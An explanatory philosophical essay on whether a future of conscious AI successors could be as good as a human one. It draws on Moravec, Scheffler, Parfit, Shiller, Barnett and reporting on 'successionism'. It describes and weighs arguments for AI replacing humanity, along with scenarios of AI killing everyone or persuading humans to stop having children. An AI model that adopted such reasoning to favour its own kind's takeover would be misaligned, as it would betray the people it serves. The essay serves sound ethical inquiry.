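# Moral intuition and self-interest in judging human and successor futures

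## What the dispute is about

The dispute is about whether a future civilisation of humans would be better than one of conscious artificial minds, if both lasted equally long and contained equal amounts of friendship, discovery and pleasure. In the first future, humans spread from Earth through the galaxy, and their descendants live good lives around other stars for millions of years. In the second, humans die out, and conscious artificial minds spread through the galaxy and live good lives there instead. *After Life* (Moravec 1989) describes something close to the second future, a civilisation expanding outward from the sun and "converting nonlife into mind", though Hans Moravec, a roboticist, expected uploaded human minds to be part of it.

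Many people feel sure that it is. Their reasons are harder to identify because the question omits many details, which readers fill in themselves. Someone who pictures machines killing humans is objecting at least partly to the killing. Someone else may doubt that a machine could feel pleasure at all, even if the question stipulates that it can, and a parent may simply be thinking of their children.

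Moral intuition and self-interest are easier to separate in a case where humanity dwindles over five hundred comfortable years because people have few children, and the last humans die of old age. Nobody alive today dies any sooner, and neither do their grandchildren. If the AI future still seems worse, either something besides fear for oneself and one's family supports that judgment, or the fear has persisted after the threat is gone. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett sorts the possible grounds for preferring humans into three moral perspectives, and it matters a lot which of them a person holds.

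### Four outcomes

A successor is a non-human mind or population, usually artificial, that would take over running civilisation from humans. A human outcome is a long-run future that humans and their descendants direct, and a successor outcome is one that successors direct. Replacement is a successor outcome in which no humans are left. People arguing about AI "taking over" tend to confuse four situations that these terms distinguish.

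In one possible future, humans stay in charge and AI remains a tool, however capable it becomes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in May 2026 that his company wants to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them". The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this remark with his earlier, stranger predictions.

Humans and successors may also exist together. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) describes one such arrangement in detail. Robot companies do the work on Earth, taxes on those companies pay for a human retirement that starts earlier and earlier in life, and only humans vote. The companies behave because their makers have built something like the whole of corporate law into their motives. Anyone who wants to grow far beyond human limits must give up legal standing as a human, take a severance payment and leave the planet. In space, superintelligent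 minds redesign themselves without answering to human voters. Humans are not replaced and live comfortably, but this is still a successor outcome because other minds control nearly all of the future.

In both remaining outcomes, successors replace humanity, and the two could look identical from the outside. In one, the successors have experiences and their lives go well. In the other, they build the same cities and launch the same probes but feel nothing. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel reports that Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asks, shouldn't humans let it? The comparison supports replacement only if the successors are conscious.

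The parties disagree mainly about how replacement by minds whose lives go well compares with a future that humans direct. Few people defend replacement by systems that experience nothing. But a researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that human extinction was acceptable because AIs have learned from human text, and in that sense the human spirit would live on. His reasoning would cover even systems that experience nothing, since the human spirit would live on in a library in the same sense.

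What kind of replacement the world would actually get is a separate question, and it is easy to build an unargued answer into the comparison. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, rejected the idea that machines must lack some vital ingredient. He thought that every supposed proof of this assumes its conclusion. He argued that human thinking is flexible because the brain runs many methods side by side and switches when one gets stuck, and that anyone who saw a machine do the same would call it conscious. A doubter will object to that last step, because switching methods is a behavior and doesn't show that the machine experiences anything.

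Knowing whether the AI is aligned does not help either. An unaligned AI does not share or serve human preferences, but it may still have experiences and interests of its own. A future full of unaligned AIs could therefore be rich in experience or have none.

Merger doesn't fit neatly into any of the four outcomes. In *After Life*, Moravec imagined a robot surgeon who simulates a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time. The patient checks each simulated layer against the original tissue, which the surgeon then removes, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. If that patient survives, a galaxy of such minds might count as a human outcome. If the patient died on the table, the outcome is replacement, and the minds' human origin has only sentimental value. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay from around the turn of the century, argues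 for the second reading. It compares the relation between a mind with perfect memory, new senses and vastly faster thought and its human original to roughly that between an adult and the baby they once were, whom the adult knows only from what others tell them. It is unclear whether this comparison rules out survival, since most people do think they were once babies, but it shows that the claim "we will become the machines" needs an argument.

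### The moral terms

A moral intuition is a judgement about what is good, bad, right or wrong that seems true to a person who has not inferred it from an argument. Most people who think the human galaxy is better hold that view as a moral intuition.

Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. Partiality means giving extra weight to some beings because of their relation to oneself. A personal interest is someone's stake in their own survival and welfare, and a family interest is their stake in the survival and welfare of relatives and descendants. Most people accept a parent's partiality towards a child. It is much less settled whether a similar partiality towards the human species is justified. Samuel appeals to this kind of partiality in Vox with the remark that "we're valuable to us."

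Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare, whoever enjoys it. Suppose, for illustration, that the human galaxy holds a trillion people over its whole history, each with a lifetime welfare of 50, and that the AI galaxy holds two trillion minds at the same level. The sums are 50 trillion and 100 trillion. Suppose also that the AI galaxy begins with the early deaths of all eight billion people alive today, and count each death as a loss of the full 50 units. The total loss is 0.4 trillion, less than a hundredth of the gap. A total utilitarian regrets the deaths but still ranks the AI galaxy far higher. If the AIs feel nothing, however, they add nothing to the sum, and the human galaxy ranks far higher. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued on broadly impartial grounds that humans should make way for artificial creatures with better lives.

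On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is so for particular people, which in this dispute usually means people already alive. Neither the two trillion AIs nor the trillion future humans would have been worse off for never existing, so only the 0.4 trillion that today's people stand to lose counts, and it decides the matter against the AI galaxy. In the version where humanity dwindles over five hundred years, however, today's people lose almost nothing, so the view gives little reason to preserve humanity beyond protecting those already alive.

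Longtermists think effects on the far future are a main concern of morality, because so many lives may be lived then. Longtermism doesn't settle whether those lives should be human or those of our successors, so longtermists can take either side.

Finally, moral realists think that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone values, and anti-realists deny it. Faggella told his audience that they could tie morality forever to 23 chromosomes or ask "the cosmic questions", a choice that makes most sense if there are cosmic answers. Samuel replies that there is no cosmic vantage point and that value is always value to someone. Realism is only loosely linked to siding with successors, and anti-realism to siding with humans. An anti-realist may care a great deal about artificial minds, and a realist may think it objectively true that people are entitled to favour their own kind.

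### From "mind children" to "successionism"

The idea that machines might be the next stage of evolution is at least as old as Samuel Butler's nineteenth-century novel *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants destroy most of their machines to stay human. Moravec, by contrast, approved of the prospect in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and did not think it a tragedy. In a 1995 Wired interview, excerpted by Elon University, he said that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. Minsky adopted Moravec's phrase "mind-children" and refused to think in terms of "us" and "them". He said that robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children."

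Much of the argument here depends on the family metaphor. Parents hope that their children will outlive them, so if the machines are children, their survival is something to hope for too. The metaphor fits less well if the machines replace humanity, because having children does not usually require other people's children to stop existing. It also makes the case for successors partial, since it implies that the machines matter because they are ours. An impartial case would have to apply equally to minds built by another species.

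The New Atlantis essay raises a different difficulty. To make the post-human world attractive, its advocates have to describe goods that humans recognise, but the beings who live there may not share them. A distant lemur-like ancestor placed in a modern city would feel an animal's fear and could not have imagined a good human life. The essay concludes that whether the robots' world is superior is an open question. That seems right, but the example also gives us reason to distrust human alarm about that world, since the lemur's fear would have been a poor guide to whether human lives are worth living.

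Moravec's idea still circulates. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner where, in a guest's paraphrase, the host marvelled that those present were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically.

Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. Critics use the word as an accusation, and some defenders accept it. The best-known exchange on the subject is a private quarrel between Elon Musk and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. In April 2026 Musk told a federal court in Oakland that Page had called him a "specieist" in 2015, after Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and Musk worried that he was ignoring the risks. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" Musk testified (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google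 co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

Accounts differ on when the argument took place. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist' Who Prefers Humans* follows the New York Times in placing the insult at Musk's 44th birthday party, in the Napa Valley in 2015. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* relies on Walter Isaacson's biography, which puts the argument at a birthday party in 2013. Musk's testimony is also one side's version, given by a plaintiff suing OpenAI for betraying its founding purpose. None of this is good evidence of what Page believes. The charge is older than the quarrel. Moravec wrote of "human chauvinists" in 1989, and The New Atlantis listed "speciesism" among the accusations that defenders of humanity could expect.

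From 2022, the effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc, promoted the idea more loudly. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wants AI development to go as fast as possible and has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The word "successionism" spread later, in 2025 and 2026. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay that was online by October 2025, applies it to ideologies that present the replacement of humanity by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. The essay mostly argues that we should expect such ideologies to spread because thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and a story in which the bad ending is a good one relieves the pain. That may well be true of some people, but it would not show that they are wrong. David A. Price called people with this view the "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay, as Landymore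 reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

Samuel's article brought the subject to a general audience in May 2026. In September 2025 she had attended an invitation-only symposium on the "worthy successor", which Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences. Some of the people she met there were transhumanists, who want technology to improve humans and keep some version of them going. Others hoped for descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. A biologist wanted AI to design the merger of humans with machines and then control its own evolution, and he expected only a select group of people to make it through.

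Vox presents this as a highly influential current of thought, pointing to guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American policy. Their attendance shows that people at those organizations are curious, but not how many of them agree. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said that AI should remain a tool. Samuel also mentions investors who have praised e/acc thinkers or put the label in their social media profiles. Liking fast technological progress is very different from welcoming human extinction, and the article gives no count of the people who welcome extinction.

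### Three questions

The first question is whether personal and family interests distort the judgement that a human future is better than a successor future. Nearly everyone who makes the comparison is a human who could lose their own life, and often their children. This is a reason to suspect bias but not yet evidence of it, because a person with a stake in a conclusion can still be right. Showing distortion requires some sign that the judgement changes when the stake does.

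Whether it is reasonable to care about one's own interests is a separate question from whether those interests matter to the long run, and people can agree on one while disagreeing on the other. The interests of people now alive, and of the relatives they will know, span perhaps a century and a half, while a galactic civilisation might last for millions of years. Someone could therefore think it reasonable to care about their own survival and still think it makes almost no difference to how good the far future is.

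The remaining question is how much human-centred intuitions are worth. They might be evidence that something valuable would be lost with humanity, or merely a prejudice in favour of one's own kind. They might also express a loyalty that, like a parent's, needs no impartial justification. Each reading implies a different response to someone who says "I just think the human future is better" and offers no argument.

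The same questions apply to people who welcome successors. Moravec admitted he was disappointed by the thought of his artificial progeny exploring the universe while he stared stupidly at them, and he hoped to join them by leaving his brain behind. Altman, according to The Nation, has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies. Someone who expects to be among the digital minds has a personal interest in how their future compares with the human one.

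## Different reasons for preferring a human future

Someone who says "I just think the human future is better" may have any of at least six reasons, and probably has several at once. The reasons are hard to tell apart in ordinary stories about AI because they all support the same conclusion. If machines kill everybody next year, I die, my family dies, the species ends, and so on. Philosophers have separated the reasons by using stranger cases, in which humanity ends but nobody dies early, or in which everybody gets something wonderful in exchange for having no descendants.

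### Six reasons

The most obvious reason is one's own survival. A person who cared only about that wouldn't mind what happened after their death. Concern for family extends beyond one's own death and can include people who don't exist yet, since many people want grandchildren.

Concern for everyone now alive is a different reason from self-interest, even though the two usually support the same choices. Suppose an engineer could shut down a murderous AI only by staying in the building with it. She has a strong reason to stay if she cares about everyone alive, but a strong reason to run if she cares only about her own survival.

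Someone who values the continuation of the species wants humans to exist in ten thousand years, whoever they turn out to be. They would think something had gone wrong even if the last humans died old and contented.

Wanting human values and culture to continue is different from wanting humans to survive, because AIs could in principle carry on our music, mathematics and sense of fairness, and humans could drop all three. More generally, *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the different senses of that word, argues that whether we should prevent human extinction often depends on what we mean by humanity, which depends on what we value about humans.

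Finally, someone may prefer a human future because they believe it would contain more impartial value, such as more happiness, with human happiness counting no more than any other. This belief is partly a prediction, so someone who prefers a human future only for this reason should prefer the AI future if they learn that the AIs' lives would go better.

### Three moral perspectives

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) uses his coarser division into three moral perspectives to assess the value of aligning AI with human preferences and the value of delaying advanced AI.

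Barnett thinks alignment may be roughly neutral for a longtermist total utilitarian, since unaligned AIs would presumably satisfy their own preferences instead of ours. Alignment would matter a great deal if it made conscious beings more likely, but he sees considerations on both sides of whether it would. The value of delaying AI for the sake of alignment is then just as uncertain.

Species preservationism, his name for the view that the survival of the human species matters in itself, supports much firmer conclusions. On this view, alignment is clearly valuable because most humans badly want not to die, and AIs that shared this preference would protect them. Delay is also clearly valuable if AI poses any non-negligible risk to the species.

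Alignment is also clearly valuable on near-termist and person-affecting views, which focus on people who exist now or soon will. But delaying AI would deprive these people of the wealth and medicine it might bring, and some of them would die before those benefits arrived. Barnett guesses that delay does them more harm than good if the chance of extinction, or something about as bad, is below one in three. He takes that figure from the economist Chad Jones. In Jones's models, a risk that large is worth taking only under some assumptions about how people value extra wealth and years of life.

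One of his examples shows how much the last two perspectives can differ. Suppose delaying a cure for ageing by a hundred years would lower the probability of human extinction by one percentage point. A species preservationist could accept the delay. But of the eight billion people alive today, the lower risk would save 80 million in expectation, while billions would die before the cure arrived.

In a footnote, Barnett asks readers to check why they want to preserve the species. If their reasons are utilitarian, the first analysis applies. If their reasons are selfish or focused on the present generation, the analysis of near-termism applies. If neither explains their preference, he suggests they reflect on why they care about an abstract category rather than actual individuals, happiness, or the satisfaction of preferences.

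This is a good exercise, but it offers too few answers. It groups selfish reasons with concern for the present generation, though an 85-year-old and a five-year-old have very different selfish interests in delay. It also leaves out culture. Someone who wants people to go on playing Bach and cricket isn't necessarily selfish or a utilitarian, and may not care about a biological category at all. Barnett says his three perspectives don't cover every possible view. But he guesses that many people think extinction is far worse than he does because they are species preservationists. Some of them may instead care about culture, or disagree with him about how much impartial value the AIs would produce. He thinks the speciesism of species preservationism is "a decent reason to reject" it.

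### Changing one thing at a time

An asteroid and an AI takeover could each kill everyone, but Barnett points out that the asteroid would leave no civilisation behind, whereas unaligned AIs would probably build their own. People who fear for themselves, their families or their neighbours have the same reason to object to both, and so does a species preservationist. For someone who cares about impartial value, the loss from the asteroid is everything humanity might have become. The loss from the takeover is only the difference between what humans and AIs would have made of the future, which could favour the AIs. Nick Bostrom's "astronomical waste" argument ranks preventing existential catastrophe far above speeding up technology. Barnett thinks people misapply it to AI when they treat replacement by AIs as if it would leave no civilisation at all.

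In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that you live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid destroys the Earth thirty days after you die. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after one's own death. In this doomsday scenario, concern for your own survival gives you no reason to mind the asteroid. But your children and friends would still die early, and Scheffler notes that horror at this can be strong enough to hide whatever else you feel.

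His infertility scenario removes that horror as well. He borrows it from P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which the last recorded birth was more than twenty-five years ago. Everyone alive can still live a normal lifespan, but no one will be left after the youngest dies. The only loss to families is that those who wanted children or grandchildren won't have them.

Even that loss disappears if people choose the ending, as they do when humanity dwindles over five comfortable centuries. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction, Would That Be So Bad?*, imagines a faster version, in which a superintelligent AI persuades everyone that having children is wrong and the species dies out over about 120 years. The example works here only if the AI's arguments are honest and nobody is forced to accept them.

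Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, imagines that people discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and humanity ends when they have all died. Because the choice benefits them all, concern for oneself, one's family and everyone now alive counts in favour of extinction.

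That wouldn't be bad on a person-affecting view, whose central claim Parfit calls the Narrow Telic Principle. He rejects the principle with an example. Clare can conceive a child now who will live to forty, with a life well worth living, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think it would be worse if she didn't wait, even though it wouldn't be worse for the child she conceives now, who would otherwise never have existed.

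So an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, which defeats one defence of the thousand-year bargain but doesn't show that the bargain is bad. Clare has one child either way, and Parfit admits that it is harder to say whether an outcome is better because it contains more people with good lives. He thinks it would probably be very much worse if there were no future people, given what they could achieve over the next million or billion years. That reason alone does not require the achievements to be human.

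The table shows whether each reason, taken alone, gives grounds to object to each outcome when that outcome is compared with a long and good human future. The last two rows adapt possibilities that Scheffler raises in a footnote.

| Outcome | Own survival | Family | Everyone now alive | Species | Values and culture | Impartial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone now | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
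| AI kills everyone and builds a conscious civilisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, depending on what the AIs keep | Only if the AI future holds less value |
| An asteroid destroys the Earth thirty days after one's own death | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone becomes infertile | No | Only for those who want descendants | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone freely decides to have no children | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
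| Everyone chooses a thousand-year life without children | No, counts in favour | No, counts in favour | No, counts in favour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone freely decides to have no children, and conscious AIs carry on human culture | No | No | No | Yes | No | Only if the AI future holds less value |
| Humans survive but abandon today's values | No | No | No | No | Yes | Only if their lives are worse |

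The entries for species, culture and impartial value are the same in every case where humanity ends and nothing follows. So someone who feels that a voluntary, painless end would be a tragedy can't tell from that feeling alone which of the three they care about. They also have to ask whether it would still be a tragedy if somebody else came next.

The "No" entries depend on the assumption that the last people are comfortable and reasonably calm, which makes a few of them less certain than they look. People in an infertile world might have nobody to look after them in old age, which would give them a selfish reason to object. They might also despair. Torres's no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis is that knowing humanity is about to end could cause suffering that other disasters don't.

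### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, roughly as one might distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short. People disagree about whether being extinct would also be bad.

On equivalence views, human extinction itself adds nothing to the badness of how it comes about. An equivalence theorist thinks a war that kills everyone is worse than a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity only because it kills the remaining one per cent. If everybody freely stopped having children, these theorists would see nothing bad about the result. They disagree about whether a sudden and painless death for everyone would be bad, because some follow Epicurus in thinking that death doesn't harm the person who dies.

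Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a view of this kind through contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would be lost, existing people would suffer or die, and existing people would experience psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two.

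On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, even if extinction comes about gently. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". The size of the further loss depends on what a person thinks the future would have contained. Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years. Others mourn the art that nobody would see or the scientific work left unfinished.

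Pro-extinctionists think human extinction would be better than our continued existence, though almost all of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about. The philosopher David Benatar argues that existence contains pleasure, which is good, and pain, which is bad. Nonexistence contains neither, and in his view the absence of pain is good while the absence of pleasure is not bad. He therefore favours extinction, but only through people choosing not to have children. Others point to the damage humans do to other life on Earth.

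These views match the six reasons fairly well. People who care only about existing people, whether themselves, their family or everyone now alive, usually hold an equivalence view. Those who care about the species, culture or impartial value hold a further-loss view, unless they expect the future to contain more bad than good.

The classification is less helpful when successors take over, because the world is then not empty after *Homo sapiens* dies out. Torres points out that some longtermist philosophers use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. On that definition, if AIs counted as our descendants and had comparable moral status, they could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. A total utilitarian who prefers the AI galaxy is a pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*, and may be a further-loss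 theorist if it includes the AIs. Two people can therefore both say that we must avoid human extinction while one of them works to replace *Homo sapiens*. When discussing further-loss views, Torres mostly sets aside AIs with moral status and considers an AI with no moral value of its own.

*Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (Vilaça, 2026), a published reply to Torres, is mostly about method. Vilaça complains that Torres claims philosophers lack a robust framework for the subject without reviewing their work, and that Torres describes transhumanists from just two texts by Bostrom. He also objects to Torres's label "digital eugenics" for a paper Vilaça co-wrote. He says the paper is only about what humans should do if their extinction were already imminent and irreversible, and that it suggests making silicon-based successors to preserve some human value would be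 better than doing nothing.

The complaint about the label seems fair on that description. Vilaça also allows that the three-way overview may be a useful introduction, but says the criteria for treating these positions as the main ones are unclear. That criticism is weaker, because being extinct can make things worse, make them better or make no difference, and each position corresponds to one of these answers. A more serious limitation is that the category of further-loss views includes the lover of Bach, the species preservationist and the total utilitarian, who would disagree about nearly every AI future.

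### What the infertility case shows

Scheffler thinks that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do, even though none of them would die any sooner. Everyone now alive will also die before very long, yet few people conclude from this that their work is pointless. The infertile world differs only in that no new people would be born. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love.

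Scheffler considers several ways of explaining away the idea that the end of humanity would trouble people more than their own deaths do. One is that people in the infertile world are upset because they grew up expecting humanity to continue, whereas everyone grows up expecting to die. Scheffler doubts that knowing from childhood that they were the last generation would help, since such people might never gain confidence in what they were doing. Another is that people mind the end of society. He replies that if nobody's life gets shorter, "the end of society" is another name for the absence of future people. He takes more seriously the worry that the last generation would have nobody to care for them, so he imagines giving them robot carers. Even then, he finds it incredible that people would face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths.

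His evidence is a novel and his own sense of how people would react, which he calls a conjecture, but it is a plausible one. A review in Boston Review describes the reaction as demoralisation at a separate catastrophe that happens after your death, and finds it understandable regardless of how you feel about dying yourself. If many people would react this way, concern for humanity's future can't just be fear of one's own death.

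Barnett starts from the same fact about mortality and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks extinction by AI would be bad mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time, and that this would not be far worse than the deaths from ageing those people already face. Both can be right, because Scheffler describes what people care about and Barnett judges how bad an outcome would be. But if Scheffler is right, Barnett's comparison leaves out what many people mind most about extinction.

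People could still have a self-interested reason to care about the future when their lives are not at stake. Scheffler argues that much of what we do would lose its point if no one lived after us. A cancer researcher may know that the cure will come after her death, but her work has a point only if there will be patients to treat. He suspects that even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might mean less in a world without a future. He also thinks people find it comforting to imagine the future as a place where they would still have friends, or at least feel at home. So perhaps people want humanity to continue mainly because their own lives would feel hollow otherwise.

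One of Scheffler's thought experiments answers part of this objection. In it, a powerful being offers the people of the infertile world a choice between restoring a future with new generations and taking a drug that makes them falsely believe they have one. If they only wanted to feel that their lives had a point, either offer would do. Scheffler expects that we wouldn't regard the two as equally good.

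The drug example doesn't rule out a subtler version of the objection, that people want their lives to actually have a point and need future people for that. This may well be true of a composer who longs for posthumous fame. If he sees nothing to like in a flourishing humanity that has completely forgotten his music, he was mostly thinking of himself. But the objection doesn't fit the cancer researcher well. Her work has a point because it would spare other people pain, so their absence can make her life worse only if she already cares about them.

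Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on Scheffler's lectures, doubted that so much of life would lose its value, and Frankfurt thought that whatever we value for its own sake might be unaffected. Their doubts count against Scheffler's account of meaning, but they also weaken the charge of hidden self-interest. If my life would still be worth living in an infertile world, and the end of humanity would trouble me anyway, then I am not troubled only because my own life would lose its meaning.

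All of this compares having human descendants with having nobody, rather than with having successors. In the footnote used for the table's last two rows, Scheffler imagines that a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly appears on Earth as humans disappear. He thinks they might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours. But he doubts that their existence would seem as good to us as our own survival, partly because they wouldn't give us the personal relation to the future that we want. That makes the preference for humans over successors look more self-regarding than the wish for somebody to come after us. It also suggests that the preference might weaken if the successors were AIs who had grown up among humans, spoke our languages and remembered us.

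## The impartial case for successors and the intuitions against it

Someone who judges impartially has no automatic reason to want the future to be human. Derek Shiller concludes that humanity should one day arrange its own peaceful extinction. Barnett makes the much weaker claim that anyone who prefers a human future on impartial grounds should offer some evidence that it would contain more value. He hasn't seen much evidence of this.

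### Shiller's argument

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match natural minds in any morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, emotion, friendship and artistic insight. It also assumes that leaving out human failings will be comparatively easy, since a designer needn't copy what evolution produced. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made anyone happy, so we age, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly.

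Shiller's moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. Resources are finite, and he thinks the same land, energy and effort would produce more well-being in artificial creatures than in humans. He concludes that once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better and take fewer resources to sustain, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and use the resources for the new creatures.

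Shiller's proposal to replace humanity with artificial successors is milder than it sounds. He rules out force and suicide, and doesn't want to bar anyone from having children. Each human generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He thinks replacement is "the good and decent thing" to do, but allows that we might do nothing wrong by carrying on as we are. The result is close to the case where humanity dwindles comfortably over five centuries, except that successors take over at the end.

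Shiller defends the principle by starting from its mirror image, which he expects most people to accept: we should not improve our own well-being if doing so reduces the well-being of future generations by far more, even if our choice affects who they are. Anyone who thinks it wrong to wreck the climate for economic gain believes something like this. Climate policy changes which people meet and when they have children, so it affects who will exist, as Clare's choice does in Parfit's example.

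Suppose one policy leads to people with a welfare of 30 and another leads to different people with a welfare of 60. If it is wrong to choose the 30, it must be because 30 is less than 60, since the choice lowers nobody's welfare. By the same reasoning, a small sacrifice that leads to yet other people with a welfare of 90 looks better than the 60, and Shiller sees no good way to accept one comparison and reject the other. He adds that most big policies do both harm and good in the far future, so if we had reasons to avoid the harm but none to bring about the good, we could hardly do anything.

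One possible limit on our duty to the future is that we mustn't make it worse than it is already on course to be, but needn't make it better. Shiller answers in a footnote that when everything depends on what we choose, it isn't clear that the future is on any course. This is not very convincing, since people would go on having children if nobody did anything unusual. Another possible limit is a good enough life. Someone could think it matters a lot to lift future people's welfare from 30 to 60, where life is good, and much less to lift it from 60 to 90. Shiller shows that this difference in importance can't depend on whether anyone's welfare is raised or lowered, but it could still depend on the level of welfare.

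### Which premise to reject

Shiller accepts that skeptics can treat the argument's conclusion as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and which one they reject depends on their intuitions.

People who feel that a machine couldn't really be happy reject the assumption about artificial minds. Shiller calls this very reasonable, especially the worry that we could never know whether a machine was happy. He argues briefly that machines could have experiences. If artificial parts can do what neurons do, the right arrangement of them would act as we do, and we credit animals with experiences because they behave like us through similar processes. He warns that doubt about machine minds doesn't answer the moral question. Someone with no other objection would have to welcome replacement once a good enough theory of consciousness removed that doubt. Most people who dislike the idea would probably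 still dislike it then, which suggests that they have other reasons.

Another common intuition is that the artificial lives would not be better, because flaws and struggle give human life its depth. Shiller grants that a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. Still, it would be an odd coincidence if humans had just the right amount of misery, and parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that solvency will mean more to them later. If obstacles improve a life, designers can include them, even personal flaws such as a gambling problem or a habit of failing at love. Even if designed obstacles are worth less than those that arise by chance, a designed creature would also face plenty of undesigned ones, such as bad weather and other people's tastes.

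Some people would rather improve humans than replace them. Shiller replies that building a good life from scratch is probably easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed for easy repair. This forecast could be wrong. He also replies that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space.

Another objection is that humans add to the variety of the world, as pandas and blue whales do. Shiller thinks that designers could make artificial creatures far more varied than humans, who share one basic body plan and much the same goals. It may also be unfair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. If the species has value in itself, he thinks a token population in small communities would preserve it. A further objection appeals to naturalness, since no artificial creature could be the product of undirected natural forces. Shiller calls it ad hoc to treat that origin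 as a chief virtue.

People with a person-affecting view reject the Future Beneficence Principle, at least where a choice changes who will exist. Shiller calls the claim that we owe future generations little extreme and says few people have accepted it, but Clare's case is a better reply to the person-affecting view.

The simplest intuition is loyalty, the feeling that this is *our* species. A loyal person can accept every forecast in the paper and still deny that impartiality is the right standard. Shiller finds the attachment understandable, but he groups it with well-known biases in favour of one's own sex, subculture or race, and asks readers to set it aside. His case is weakest here, because he doesn't explain why loyalty to a species is more like racism than like loyalty to a family.

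Better artificial lives give us a reason to create artificial creatures, but they give humans a reason to disappear only if the two populations compete for the same resources. They would compete on one crowded planet, but in a galaxy humans could keep the Sun and leave the successors a hundred billion other stars. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, suggests a similar bargain, in which current values govern the surrounding region of space and distant places are used to produce as much value as possible. A strict maximiser would still want the successors to have the Sun too. But letting humans keep it would sacrifice very little value, and it would insure against the possibility that the successors feel nothing.

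Shiller's reasoning also applies to other animals. He thinks it about as plausible that we should end all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much and artificial creatures could use the space better. Readers who accept the argument about humans but reject the one about animals might ask themselves which premise differs.

### Barnett's weaker claim

Barnett argues against the popular view that delaying AI is enormously valuable because it would leave more time for safety research and so lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. This view relies on the astronomical waste argument, which assumes that the catastrophe leaves no civilisation behind, as he showed with the asteroid comparison. If AIs would carry on without us, the view also requires that their civilisation be worth much less than ours.

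Barnett accepts that someone could supply this premise by arguing that the AIs might have no experiences, create immense suffering, or care less than humans do about bringing good lives into existence. But he objects that the effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) who use the argument rarely defend any of these claims, and that many of them expect AIs to be conscious. He suspects that they are relying on a preference for the human species instead.

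He is right that the argument needs the extra premise, but his explanation of why people don't state it is less convincing. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* he cites his own Twitter poll as a sign that many effective altruists picture unaligned AI as a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Someone who thinks AI futures are worthless because they would be full of paperclips has made a prediction, perhaps a bad one, but hasn't shown favouritism towards humans.

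### Whether successors would feel anything

Barnett thinks consciousness probably arises in any mind that is complex enough. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago and their nervous systems share almost no structures. He also points to theories that explain consciousness by how a mind handles information. On global workspace theory, for instance, a thought is conscious when it becomes available to many parts of the mind at once, which does not require biology.

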